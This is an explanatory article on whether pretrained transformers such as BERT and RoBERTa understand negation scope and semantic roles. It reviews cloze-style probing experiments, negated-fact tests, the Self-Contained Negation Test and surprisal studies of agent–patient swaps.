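# Negation and semantic roles in pretrained transformers: what the models learn and how it is tested

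## What are compositional meaning, negation scope and semantic roles?

Transformers are the neural networks behind almost all current language technology. A pretrained transformer has already learned from a very large body of text by predicting words in it. Researchers interested in grammar and meaning have studied BERT, which Google released in 2018, more closely than any other pretrained transformer. Much of this research tests whether such a model works out a sentence's meaning from how its words fit together or relies mostly on which words occur. Most of the evidence comes from tests of negation and of semantic roles, meaning who did what to whom.

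### Same words, different meaning

"Ana called Ben" and "Ben called Ana" contain the same words, so somebody who had only a list of the words could not tell the sentences apart. "It was a bird" and "it was not a bird" differ by one word but contradict each other.

Compositional semantics studies how the meaning of a sentence follows from the meanings of its words and the way they combine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), the meanings of the parts of a phrase or sentence and the way they are put together fully determine the meaning of the whole. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, describe this as a repeated process in which words combine into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, until the sentence is complete. In "The kitten sleeps quietly", for example, the meanings of "the kitten" and "sleeps quietly" combine to give the meaning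 of the sentence.

Compositionality explains how people understand sentences they have never met before, and why people who understand one sentence also understand related ones. Pavlick (2022), in *Semantic Structure in Deep Learning*, gives the standard example: a system that can understand "John loves Mary" should therefore be able to understand "Mary loves John". Linguists call this property systematicity. They disagree about how systematic people are, and idioms such as "pull strings" are hard to reconcile with a strict version of compositionality, but short sentences like Pavlick's don't raise these problems.

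### Negation: the cue and its scope

A negation cue is the word, group of words or affix that negates. In *SEM 2012 Shared Task*, Morante and Blanco (2012), who organised a competition for software that analyses negation, count single words ("never"), groups of words ("no longer", "by no means") and affixes ("im-", "-less") as cues. Negation scope is the part of the sentence that the cue negates. In "it was not a bird", the cue is "not" and the scope is everything else, "it was … a bird". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) still uses much the same definitions.

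Scope matters because a cue rarely negates everything around it. In "Ana, who did not call Ben, went home," the call did not happen, but Ana did go home. A system that only detected the "not" could easily get this wrong. One sentence can also contain several cues, each with its own scope, as in this example that Morante and Blanco take from Conan Doyle: "After his habit he said nothing, and after mine I asked no questions." The cue "nothing" covers the first half and "no" covers the second. Annotators have to settle some points by convention. Morante and Blanco include the subject in the scope, while an earlier collection of annotated biomedical text left it out.

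Negation is common. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) cites counts that put it in over 28% of sentences in books, 27% in conversations and about 9% in Wikipedia. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain any trouble it has with "not". But negation takes many other forms. The paper lists 214 cues, 167 of them affixal ("unable", "careless"), whereas most earlier attempts to improve models dealt with little besides "not", "n't" and "never".

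### Agent and patient

A semantic role, also called a thematic role or argument role, is the part a participant plays in an event. In "Ana called Ben", Ana is the agent, who does the action, and Ben is the patient, the one it is done to. "Ben was called by Ana" describes the same event, so the roles stay the same even though the names have changed places.

"Ben was called by Ana" and "Ben called Ana" both begin with Ben and end with Ana. Only the words "was" and "by" show that Ben receives the call in the first sentence rather than making it, as he does in the second. Always taking the first name as the agent would work for most English sentences but fail on passives. Many experiments use role reversal, which swaps the agent and patient while keeping the same words, as in "Ana called Ben" and "Ben called Ana".

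The role labels in annotated data come from *The Proposition Bank* (Palmer, Gildea and Kingsbury, 2005), which marked the roles of every verb in a large collection of parsed newspaper text. It numbered the roles separately for each verb because nobody had managed to define one set that suits all verbs. For "kick", Arg0 is the kicker and Arg1 the thing kicked. Across verbs, Arg0 is generally the typical agent and Arg1 the typical patient. A role keeps its label when its position in the sentence changes, so the window is Arg1 in both "John broke the window", where it is the object, and "The window broke", where it is the subject.

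### What a pretrained transformer does with a sentence

A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The original English BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Masked Language Models*). The network turns each token into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, so word order is available to the model from the start.

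The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in that version of BERT. Each layer outputs a new vector for every token, and it does so largely by means of attention heads, 12 to a layer. An attention head is a component that lets each token take in information from other tokens. It works in a few steps:

1. From each token's vector the head computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value.
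2. For a given token, it multiplies that token's query with the key of every token in the text. The result is one score per token.
3. It scales the scores and converts them into weights that add up to 1.
4. It adds up the values of all the tokens in proportion to those weights.

An attention head outputs softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. When the network processes "Ben was called by Ana", a head could put most of the weight for "called" on "Ana", which would add information about the caller to the verb's vector. The design doesn't guarantee that any head does this, so a head that does must have learned it during training.

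BERT's main training task is masked word prediction, which means guessing a hidden word from the words on both sides. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, then replaces 80% of these with a blank, swaps 10% for random other tokens and leaves 10% unchanged. For each selected token, the network outputs a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its computations) to make the original word more probable. RoBERTa is a BERT-type model trained on roughly ten times as much text. DistilBERT is a smaller network trained to imitate BERT.

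GPT-style models instead learn by predicting the next word, which also makes them suitable for generating text. Their attention heads can draw only on the current token and the ones before it. Nearly all the large models of 2025 and 2026 are of this kind. Jurafsky and Martin give about 100 million parameters for BERT and 405 billion for Llama 3. Findings about BERT describe an earlier generation of models and may not hold for models thousands of times its size.

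### Fine-tuning, extracted answers and the F1 score

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on one task. Researchers usually add a small classifier on top of the network and train both together on labelled examples. They often skip this step with GPT-style models because they can put the question in the input.

A common task for BERT and its relatives is extractive question answering, in which the model answers by selecting a span of a given passage. A classifier scores each token as a possible start or end of the answer. In *Compositional and Lexical Semantics in RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT*, Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci (2020) fine-tuned all three models this way on CoQA, a collection of some 127,000 questions and answers in the form of conversations about short texts. One text describes something that looked like a bird's belly, adds that it was not one, and then mentions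 a floating bottle. Asked what looked like a bird's belly, a model should select "a bottle", but if it ignores "not", it can select "a bird's belly". Semantic roles also matter. Another text contains the words "the Bolsheviks led by Lenin", where the patient comes first, while the question "Who led the Bolsheviks?" puts the agent first.

The usual measure of success is F1, a score from 0 to 100 for the word overlap between the given answer and the reference answer. It combines precision (the share of the model's words that belong to the reference) with recall (the share of the reference words that the model produced):

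F1 = 100 × 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "four years" and the model selects "nearly four years later". Half of the selected words are in the reference and no reference words are missing, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and the score is about 67, which is sensible partial credit. The measure works less well with negation. If the reference were "not a bird's belly" and the model answered "a bird's belly", the answer would mean the opposite but still score 80 (the usual scoring scripts ignore "a" and "the").

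### Why predicting words might or might not teach this

Representing phrase meaning and negation was already difficult before transformers. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) traces word prediction to the idea, from linguists of the 1950s, that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. Programs built on this idea represented each word by a single vector that summarised the words typically found near it. They handled nouns and adjectives well, but the usual way to get a vector for a phrase was to add or average the vectors of its words, which gives "Ana called Ben" and "Ben called Ana" the same result. Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, point out that "not red" should stay near the other colours yet differ from "red", and describe how best to represent this as an open problem.

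Transformers have access to word order, so they avoid the averaging problem, but the training signal for semantic roles and negation may still be weak. "Ana called Ben" and "Ben called Ana" will both appear near sentences about phones, news and plans. Negated sentences also tend to appear in similar contexts to their affirmative counterparts, since people usually say "it was not a bird" when somebody might have thought it was one. In the CoQA story, a model that ignores "not" can still predict the last words of "it was not a bird's belly" well, because the story has just mentioned the bird's belly. A network can therefore do much of its training task using word statistics alone.

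Keeping track of semantic roles and negation scope can help a model predict hidden words. In "Ana called Ben, but ___ did not pick up", the hidden word is "he", but it would be "she" if Ben had made the call. In "it was not a bird but a ___", the word "bird" is a bad guess. The surrounding text also contains clues about where negation will appear. Tan and Blanco trained a simple classifier on about 6,000 examples to predict from one sentence whether the next would contain a negation, and it did better than chance. Predicting that a negation is coming, however, requires much less than knowing what it does to the sentence.

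How far these incentives go is an empirical question, and researchers read the evidence differently. Nefdt and Potts think large language models seem to arrive at partial compositional analyses just from imitating text. Tan and Blanco hold that standard pretraining does not fully teach negation.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Lexical memorisation means answering from learned associations of particular words, without using the way those words are combined. A model asked who did the biting in "The dog bit the postman" could correctly answer "the dog" merely because "dog" and "bite" often appear together in text, even if it had never seen that sentence.

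The remedy is to ask the same question about "The postman bit the dog". The two inputs form a minimal pair, meaning they differ only in the property under test, here who has which role. A model that relies on the association will answer "the dog" both times. Pavlick sees this ambiguity as a general difficulty with large networks, since better results may come from better linguistic representations or just from more capacity to memorise which words occur together.

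Even a good minimal pair provides only part of the evidence needed to assess what a model has learned. Studies often conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether the model behaves correctly, whether it encodes the relevant information, and whether it uses that information.

Question-answering scores and word-prediction tests measure behaviour, and more than one inner process can produce correct behaviour. Nefdt and Potts make the same point about people. Someone may use "better late than never" correctly as a memorised chunk, without composing it from its parts.

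Researchers often test whether a model contains some piece of information by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) as input. A probe for semantic roles might have to distinguish the man who saw the elephant from the man the elephant saw. Pavlick warns that probes are prone to false positives. Even a probe that succeeds would not show whether the model uses the distinction.

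Pavlick thought in 2022 that the strongest evidence against the models was that probes could recover semantic roles from BERT's vectors, yet the roles did not seem to influence the model's inferences as they should. Pavlick suggested that the models represented text comparatively well but did not use those representations as well in their behaviour. Testing this requires an intervention, such as changing the activations that seem to encode who called whom and checking whether the model then names a different caller.

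## Does BERT predict different words when a sentence is negated?

BERT is trained to predict hidden words, so researchers can use the same task to test how it handles negation. They hide a word in a sentence and check whether adding "not" changes the probabilities BERT gives to possible fillers. They don't fine-tune BERT first, so whatever it gets right, it must have learned in pretraining.

### From readers to language models

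The method comes from psychology. In a cloze test, people read a sentence with a word missing and write the word they expect. The share of people who write a given word is its cloze probability. Psychologists also measure the N400, a brain response recorded by scalp electrodes about 400 milliseconds after someone reads a word. It tends to be larger when the word fits its context badly. A language model's probability for a word is similar to a cloze probability, and it matches human reading fairly well. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) reports that language model probabilities predict reading times better than cloze responses do.

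Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, turned three sets of human experiments into tests of BERT. She replaced the last word of each sentence with a blank and measured the probabilities BERT gave to possible fillers. For some items, she checked whether the word people expect was among BERT's top guesses. People expect no particular word in "A robin is not a ___", so for negation she checked which of two fixed endings, one true and one false, BERT gave the higher probability.

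She also left a full stop after the blank, to discourage BERT from treating the blank as the start of a longer phrase. Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Life after BERT*, reran her tests and found that BERT's accuracy on her common-sense items was 3% without the full stop and 52.9% with it. They saw a similar trend on her negation items.

Ettinger deliberately chose experiments in which the N400 did not reflect information that people use when they have time to think. The negation items come from a 1983 study by the psychologist Ira Fischler and colleagues, in which the N400 pattern suggested that readers still expected "bird" more than "tree" after "A robin is not a". The items are therefore hard, and BERT's errors on them resemble people's fast reactions.

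### Robins, smokers and vitamins

Ettinger took 18 nouns, such as "robin", and nine categories, such as "bird", from Fischler's materials. Each noun appears in an affirmative and a negated sentence, and each sentence has a true and a false ending, which makes 72 items but only 18 comparisons for the negated sentences. She added 64 items from a later study. These use 16 sentence frames, half of which sound natural ("Most smokers find that quitting is very ___", with "difficult" or "easy") and half less natural ("Vitamins and proteins are very ___", with "good" or "bad").

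The table shows how often each model gave the true ending the higher probability.

| Sentences | Comparisons | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, affirmative | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Simple, negated | 18 | 0% | 0% |
| Natural, affirmative | 8 | 62.5% | 75% |
| Natural, negated | 8 | 87.5% | 100% |
| Less natural, affirmative | 8 | 75% | 75% |
| Less natural, negated | 8 | 0% | 0% |

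On the simple sentences, both models always gave the higher probability to the category that matches the noun, with or without "not" in the sentence. BERT-large's top predictions after "A robin is not a" were "robin" and "bird".

Results on the natural sentences look much better, but BERT-large's 100% comes from only eight comparisons, so one error would have lowered it to 87.5%. Ettinger doubts that naturalness itself made the difference, because she thinks statements like these were probably more frequent in the training text. In that case, BERT could have learned by lexical memorisation that "quitting" and "isn't very" go with "easy", without learning what "not" does. BERT-large's other guesses fit this explanation, since it listed "romantic" among its top five words both for what a fast food dinner on a first date is and for what it isn't.

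The zeros are unlikely to be due to chance, since a model that picked endings by coin flip would get all 18 simple negated sentences wrong about once in 262,000 tries. The more serious problem is that so few items may not represent negation in general. Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, therefore extended the 18 pairs to 770 with a template and, separately, to 750 with GPT-3. Adding "not" changed BERT-base's top guess in 16.7% of the original pairs, 53.5% of the template pairs and 35.9% of the GPT-3 pairs, so they suggest that the small set had skewed earlier findings.

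I would not read too much into that increase, because a changed guess need not be a correct one.

 

In Ettinger's lists, BERT-large's first guess goes from "bird" after "A robin is a" to "robin" after "A robin is not a". This counts as a change, even though "A robin is not a robin" is false. The larger sets show that adding "not" changes BERT's predictions more often than the 18 pairs suggested, but they don't show whether the new predictions are correct.

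Lialin and colleagues also ran Ettinger's original items on 22 models. Only the two BERT models and DistilBERT scored 0% on the simple negated sentences, but no model scored above 38.9%. RoBERTa-large got 33.3%, which Lialin and colleagues take as a hint that masked word prediction can teach some sensitivity to negation. But RoBERTa-large got only 66.7% of the affirmative sentences right. A model that ignored "not" would favour the same ending in both versions of a sentence, so its two scores would add up to 100%, as these do. The score of 33.3% may therefore reflect weaker knowledge of categories rather than sensitivity to negation.

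### Negated facts

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested negation on a much larger scale. They started from LAMA, an existing collection of fill-in-the-blank statements for testing how many facts a model can recall. They negated its templates by hand, turning "The theory of relativity was developed by ___" into "The theory of relativity was not developed by ___", which produced 42,867 negated statements.

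For each pair, they checked whether the model's top guess stayed the same and calculated the correlation between the two rankings of the vocabulary, where 100 means an identical order. They reasoned that both numbers should be low, because a word that makes the original statement true makes the negated one false.

The correlations were high, between 84.8 and 88.9 for BERT-large in six of the eight groups of facts. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and gave "fly" a slightly higher probability after "cannot". A high correlation could mean little by itself, since most of the vocabulary fits neither sentence well. Kassner and Schütze checked this by comparing pairs such as "Einstein was born in ___" and "Newton was born in ___". In all but two groups, replacing the person changed the ranking significantly more than adding "not" did.

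The results for top guesses are less bleak. BERT-large's first guess stayed the same in at most 54.2% of pairs in any group, and some of the changes made sense. It completed "Lexus is owned by ___" with "Toyota" and "Lexus is not owned by ___" with "Ferrari". An unchanged guess can also be true. If BERT wrongly predicts that somebody was born in Kiev, "not born in Kiev" is a true completion, although the two answers contradict each other.

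A second experiment in the same paper found that BERT often copies a word from the nearby text, even when a human reader would ignore it. Later tests of negation had to account for this. Kassner and Schütze put a misleading word in front of statements that BERT-large had completed correctly, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", and BERT-large answered "talk". In the largest group, of 7,034 facts, putting a plausible wrong answer in front made BERT-large fail on 59.9%.

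### What should follow "A robin is not a"?

The test sentences themselves weaken these results. "A robin is a ___" has a handful of sensible endings, but "A robin is not a ___" has thousands of true ones, including "tree", "hammer" and "violin". Even a model that understood negation perfectly would have to divide its probability among all of them, because the sentence gives it no reason to pick "tree".

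Ettinger's comparison avoids part of this problem because it only requires "tree" to be more probable than "bird". But a model trained on word prediction learns from what people write, which is not always what is true. People rarely write that a robin is not a tree. "A robin is not a bird" is false, but it could appear in a quiz or a child's mistake. So a model could represent the meaning of "not" correctly and still give "bird" the higher probability.

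Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, make a similar objection based on pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people mean and what is appropriate to say. "Birds cannot fly" is a reasonable remark from somebody looking at ostriches, and it might also appear as a wrong option in an exam. Human readers assume a default setting, something like a school biology lesson, and judge the sentence false. They argue that BERT may fail to work out this setting rather than fail to understand "cannot".

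World knowledge can also distort the results. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024) point out in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* that the model's stored knowledge that robins are birds could outweigh the effect of "not" on its prediction. A wrong answer would then be weak evidence that the model cannot reverse the truth of a sentence.

The objections make BERT's failures harder to interpret, but they aren't evidence that BERT handles negation well. To get such evidence, researchers needed sentences that give the negation a purpose and rule out a particular word without relying on world knowledge.

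### Giving the negation a reason to be there

Gubelmann and Handschuh wrote pairs of sentences in which the first one supplies the only relevant fact. They built them like this:

1. They wrote a template such as "[Name] is [a profession] who doesn't like to [verb]. However, she does like to ___."
2. They filled in the names and professions from lists of 100 female names, 100 male names and 91 professions.
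3. They chose the verb separately for each model. To do so, they gave the model a sentence such as "Jessica is a printer and she likes to ___" and took its top guess, or a guess from around the 50th, 100th or 200th place.
4. They put that verb into the template and counted how often the model repeated it in the blank.

RoBERTa-large's top guess for Jessica the printer was "draw". If the first sentence says that Jessica doesn't like to draw, "draw" is the one verb that cannot follow "However, she does like to". The affirmative templates say that Jessica tries to draw as often as possible, so a model can repeat the verb there. The negated sentences share more words with their continuation than the affirmative ones do, so a model that merely copied familiar word sequences would repeat the verb more often after a negation.

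The best model repeated the verb in about 8% of the negated cases and 52% of the affirmative ones. However, this model was a RoBERTa-large that Gubelmann and Handschuh had fine-tuned on over 300,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a negation, so the difference cannot be credited to pretraining alone. They also found sensitivity to negation in BERT and RoBERTa without this extra training, but none in DistilBERT. XLNet often produced ungrammatical guesses unless they fine-tuned it.

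Some templates inserted a distracting sentence between the two, such as "Many people, but not Jessica, like to draw." The fine-tuned RoBERTa-large wrongly repeated the verb in no more than 12% of cases, though an irrelevant remark about the weather raised this to 30%. In other templates the second sentence was about somebody else: Jessica doesn't like to draw, but Cleopatra does like to ___. Nothing rules out "draw" here, and the RoBERTa models repeated the verb about 86% of the time, so they weren't simply avoiding any verb that had appeared after "doesn't".

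The choice of verb had a large effect on the results. When the verb to avoid was the model's own top guess, fine-tuned BERT-large wrongly repeated it in almost 40% of cases. The rate fell to about 2% when the verb ranked around 50th or lower among the model's guesses. Gubelmann and Handschuh's main results average over top guesses and 50th-place verbs, which makes the models look better than they do on the hardest cases.

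### The Self-Contained Negation Test

Kletz and colleagues reran part of this experiment and found that the affirmative and negated sentences differed in more than negation. The affirmative ones used "tries to … as often as possible" where the negated ones used "doesn't like to", and words such as "However", "So" and "really" indicated whether the second sentence would agree with the first. The results changed greatly when the researchers varied "does" and "really" separately. When the second sentence contained both words, BERT-large repeated the verb in 100% of affirmative cases and 96.3% of negated ones, so negation made little difference. When it contained neither, the rates were 24.6% and 3.3%.

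Those last two figures point to another flaw. If a model repeats the verb in only a quarter of affirmative cases, its failure to repeat it after a negation is weak evidence that the negation affected its prediction. In one of their examples, Maria is a doctor who tries to "pad" as often as possible, and the model predicted that she likes to "teach". When the sentence was changed so that she doesn't like to pad, the model predicted "follow", and the original test counted this as a success.

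Their replacement, the Self-Contained Negation Test, starts from an affirmative pair of sentences, such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___." For each model, Kletz and colleagues kept only the combinations of name, profession and verb for which the model's top guess was the verb, so the repetition rate for the affirmative pair was 100% by construction. They collected about 360,000 combinations for each of three models and about 108,000 for RoBERTa-large. They then made one change at a time and measured how far the repetition rate fell.

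Negating only one of the two sentences rules out "smoke", so a model should predict it much less often. Negating both makes "smoke" natural again, because if Jessica doesn't like to smoke, she isn't happy to smoke. This control detects models that avoid repeating a word whenever "n't" appears. A second control puts "very" where "not" would go, which adds a word without reversing the meaning. In both controls, the rate of predicting "smoke" should fall only a little.

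| Change to the affirmative pair | Expected fall | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation in the second sentence | Large | 3.6 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| Negation in the first sentence | Large | 1.2 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
| Negation in both sentences | Small | 1.5 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
| "Very" in the second sentence | Small | 25.5 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 26.0 |

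*Fall in the repetition rate, in percentage points, as Kletz and colleagues measured it.*

BERT-base fails outright, since "very" changes its predictions far more than a negation does. BERT-large is the clearest case of a model that passes the plain test and fails the controls. It falls 44.7 points after "isn't" but also 42.9 points after "very", so the first fall is not good evidence of sensitivity to negation. For RoBERTa-base, a negation in the second sentence has little more effect than "very", but a negation in the first sentence has a much larger effect than either control.

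The test only works if the model links "she" to Jessica, so Kletz and colleagues also replaced the pronoun with a name, either the same name or a different one. With the same name, a negation should still rule out the verb. RoBERTa-base now showed falls of only 3.9 points for negation in the second sentence and 12.6 points for negation in the first, compared with 8.7 for "very", so most of its apparent ability disappeared. Kletz and colleagues cannot tell whether it failed to track the negation or treated the repeated name as a different person. BERT-large's guesses changed by more than 40 points after "isn't" whether or not the names matched, which again suggests that it was reacting to the extra word.

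RoBERTa-large did what the test requires. Its repetition rate fell by 28.9 and 64.1 points when the name was the same, well above the controls, and by at most 12.1 points when the names were different. Kletz and colleagues conclude that it has some grasp of verbal negation. However, in the main test its rate also fell by 43.5 points after a double negation, more than after "very", so part of its success may come from a tendency to avoid repetition near any "n't". It also still chose the forbidden verb in 17.2% of cases with the negation in the first sentence and 35.3% with the negation in the second.

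### What word prediction can show about pretraining

RoBERTa-large's result is the most informative about pretraining, because the model had no additional training on negation and its result held up in most of the controls. It shows that masked word prediction can teach a model to use "not" when choosing a word, at least in one kind of sentence. It doesn't explain why BERT learned less. RoBERTa's larger training corpus is one possible reason, but the two models also differ in vocabulary and training settings. In a wider comparison of models, Lialin and colleagues found that neither the amount of training text nor the type of architecture reliably predicted the scores.

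Kassner and Schütze tried to isolate the effect of pretraining by training BERT from scratch on an artificial language. The language had 200 subjects and 20 adjectives in pairs of opposites, with equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. If a subject was good, the corpus could contain both "is good" and "is not bad". For 30% of the subjects, they left out either all the affirmative or all the negated sentences and tested BERT on the missing ones. BERT correctly completed about 90% of the sentences it had seen but only about 20% of the new ones. So seeing plenty of negated examples didn't teach it the rule that connects "is good" with "is not bad". But such a small artificial corpus has far less variety than real text, and RoBERTa-large's later success suggests that the result doesn't apply to pretraining in general.

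Failure on these tests is harder to interpret than success because a model may register a negation without changing its top guess. Kletz and colleagues cite earlier work that found traces of negation in the vectors of the negated verb and its subject and object, with a stronger signal inside the negation scope. Larger models seem to behave similarly. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that they were much less accurate on negated prompts, even though the negation shifted their probabilities in a consistent direction.

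The tests are also narrow. Nearly all use "not" or "n't" with a verb and leave out most other negation cues, including affixes such as "un-". The Self-Contained Negation Test works only on models that fill in blanks, and Kletz and colleagues say it would need a complete redesign for models that generate text.

People usually fine-tuned BERT before using it. When Kassner and Schütze fine-tuned it to label sentences in their artificial language as true or false, it got every unseen sentence right.

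## Does BERT predict different verbs when agent and patient are swapped?

Researchers test semantic roles with the same fill-in-the-blank method, but they swap the agent and the patient instead of adding "not" to a sentence. They then check whether BERT changes the probability it gives to a verb.

### Waitresses and customers

Ettinger took her role items from an experiment with human readers that Wing-Yee Chow and colleagues published in 2016. One pair is "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had ___" and "The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had ___". "Served" is a good ending when the waitress is the agent and a poor one when the customer is. To get this right, a model has to identify the agent, which in these sentences is the noun just before "had", and know that waitresses serve customers.

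Chow's readers had much the same N400 response to "served" in both sentences, so the swap barely affected their first reaction. But when people had time to fill in the blank themselves, the share who wrote a given verb was on average 0.233 higher in the sentence where it fits than in the swapped one.

Ettinger left out pairs whose best verb was missing from BERT's vocabulary, leaving 88 sentences. She compared each verb's probability in the two orders and checked whether the verb people chose most often was among BERT's top five predictions. She repeated the second check with a generic word in place of one or both nouns, as in "which one the waitress had ___" or "which customer the other had ___".

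| Measure | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Verb more probable in the right order | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Verb more probable by over 0.01 | 31.8% | 43.2% |
| People's verb in the top five guesses | 27.3% | 37.5% |
| Same, with a generic patient | 26.1% | 18.2% |
| Same, with a generic agent | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Same, with both generic | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Both models favour the right order more often than the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so they make some use of word order. They do much better here than on the simple negated sentences. BERT-large's predictions also change sensibly in some pairs. After "which girl the bear had" it predicts "attacked", "killed" and "eaten", and none of these appears after "which bear the girl had". BERT-base keeps "killed" and "bitten" in both. For the waitress and the customer, both models rank "served" first in either order, although BERT-large gives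 it a probability about 0.6 higher in the correct order.

BERT scores much lower when a verb's probability in the right order has to exceed its probability in the wrong order by more than 0.01. Ettinger considers this threshold generous, given the human difference of 0.233, and concludes that BERT is less sensitive to the swap than people are. But a fixed threshold also penalises a model for being unsure which verb comes next. If BERT gives a verb a probability of 0.006 in the right order and 0.0005 in the wrong one, the pair fails even though the verb is twelve times as probable in the right order. In more than 60% of sentences, BERT-large's top five guesses missed the verb people chose, so many of the probabilities were probably small. The low scores may therefore partly reflect poor guessing of verbs rather than insensitivity to the swap.

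When the generic "one" replaced the patient, BERT-base got only one fewer of the 88 sentences right, so it seems to need only one noun. BERT-large fell from 33 correct sentences to 16, so it uses both nouns. The drop doesn't show that it uses their roles, because "customer" and "waitress" together suggest a restaurant, and a model that ignored word order would also do worse if either word were removed.

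Shivagunde and colleagues used GPT-3 to write a larger test set of 1,500 sentences of the same kind. BERT-large's top-five accuracy fell to 21.5%, and GPT-3 reached only 24.6% on its own sentences. People who completed 100 of these sentences produced the expected verb only 10% of the time, which was still better than nearly all the models' first guesses, and two annotators agreed little more than chance would predict. Most of the new sentences evidently have no single right verb. Shivagunde and colleagues also didn't compare the two orders of agent and patient, because some pairs had the same verb in both, so the scores are weak evidence about whether the models distinguish the roles.

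### Passing without assigning roles

Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci object that one of the two word orders is more likely. The training text probably contains "the waitress had served" many times and "the customer had served" rarely, so a model could give "served" the higher probability in the right sentence through lexical memorisation alone. They argue that a fair test also needs sentences with uncommon roles, such as customers serving waiters.

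This is a good reason not to treat BERT-large's 86.4% as evidence of compositional semantics. The model must do more than count words, because it still has to distinguish which noun is next to the verb, but that is much less than representing who served whom.

### Measuring surprise at the verb

Lee, Nair and Feldman tried to find out which differences between sentences the models react to. Their study, *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (Lee, Nair and Feldman, 2024), uses surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is in its context:

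S(w, c) = −log₂ P(w | c)

P(w | c) is the probability the model gives to the word w in the context c. A word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and a word with a probability of 1/32 has 5 bits. Psychologists use surprisal because it correlates with the N400. For each item, Lee and colleagues subtracted the verb's surprisal in the plausible sentence from its surprisal in the implausible one. A positive difference, or surprisal effect, means the model gave the verb a lower probability in the implausible sentence.

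The surprisal effect depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it avoids the problem with Ettinger's threshold. The verb with probabilities of 0.006 and 0.0005 has an effect of about 3.6 bits.

Lee and colleagues took their test items from Chow's experiment and an earlier one, and made verbs implausible in three ways.

| Condition | Items | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped arguments | 120 | which customer the waitress served | which waitress the customer served |
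| Changed verb form | 96 | the hearty meal was devoured | the hearty meal was devouring |
| Replaced argument | 120 | which illustrator the author had hired | which readers the author had hired |

Swapping the arguments and changing the verb form both alter the roles. For example, the meal is the patient in "was devoured" and the agent in "was devouring". Replacing an argument keeps the roles the same but introduces an unlikely participant. Human readers' N400 responds immediately to a replaced argument but barely responds to either kind of role change.

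Lee and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT-2 and two each of BERT and RoBERTa. In every model the effect was smaller for swapped arguments than for replaced ones, and the smallest GPT-2 showed no sensitivity to swaps. This pattern resembles people's first reactions. But the models' effect was by far the largest where the verb form changed, and there they differed from human readers.

Lee and colleagues think the models rely on lexical cues, meaning associations between particular words. These cues help little with the swapped sentences, which contain exactly the same words. The other two conditions introduce a new word or word form, which a model can react to without assigning a role. For example, "devoured" is more common near "meal" than "devouring" is, and the models may treat the two forms as separate vocabulary items.

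If a model instead identified the meal as the agent and then evaluated whether meals eat things, it should be able to do the same for customers who serve waitresses. People seem to treat the two cases alike, but the models don't.

The design adds to the suspicion because the surprisal effect compares one verb in two contexts in the swapped condition, but two different verb forms in the changed-verb condition. If "devouring" is rarer in general than "devoured", part of the changed-verb effect would appear whatever the subject was. Small effects in the swapped condition also don't prove that the models confuse the two nouns. Lee and colleagues examined attention heads and concluded that even the smallest GPT-2 seemed to pick out the right subject, so the weakness may lie in using the roles to judge the verb.

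### The onion that chopped the chef

Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters*, found stronger evidence that BERT uses word order. They note that word order is often redundant, because anyone who sees the words "chopped", "chef" and "onion" can guess who chopped what. The test therefore needs sentences such as "The onion chopped the chef".

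One study trained a probe for each layer of BERT-base and GPT-2 to tell from a noun's vector whether it was the subject or the object of its clause. The training data contained 864 subjects and 864 objects from annotated text. The study then swapped the subject and object in other sentences and applied the same probes to the nouns in both versions.

In the early layers, the probes relied mostly on the word itself and misclassified nouns in unusual positions. In the later layers, they classified the same noun correctly in both the original and the swapped sentence. The high average accuracy in the early layers had hidden this change, because most nouns in natural text are in their usual role.

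They also checked whether a noun's approximate position would be enough by training and testing probes on sentences scrambled so that no word moved more than two places. These probes did no better than chance on nouns in unusual roles, so the original probes must have used finer information about word order than whether a noun came early or late.

These results are compatible with Lee and colleagues' small effects, because a noun's vector can contain information that barely changes the prediction of a verb. Also, the probes tested subject and object, which match agent and patient in sentences like "The chef chopped the onion" but not in passives. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) separates grammatical from semantic roles by including passives. In one of its examples, a readout from inside a language model favoured "doctor" over "lawyer" whenever the doctor was the agent, whether the doctor came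 first or second in the sentence.

Lee and colleagues also raise an objection about animacy, the property of being alive and sentient. Chefs are animate and onions aren't, and language models track this difference well. In *When Language Models Fall in Love*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023) gave models stories about things like a peanut in love and found that the models began to treat the peanut as animate, though they adapted less well than people.

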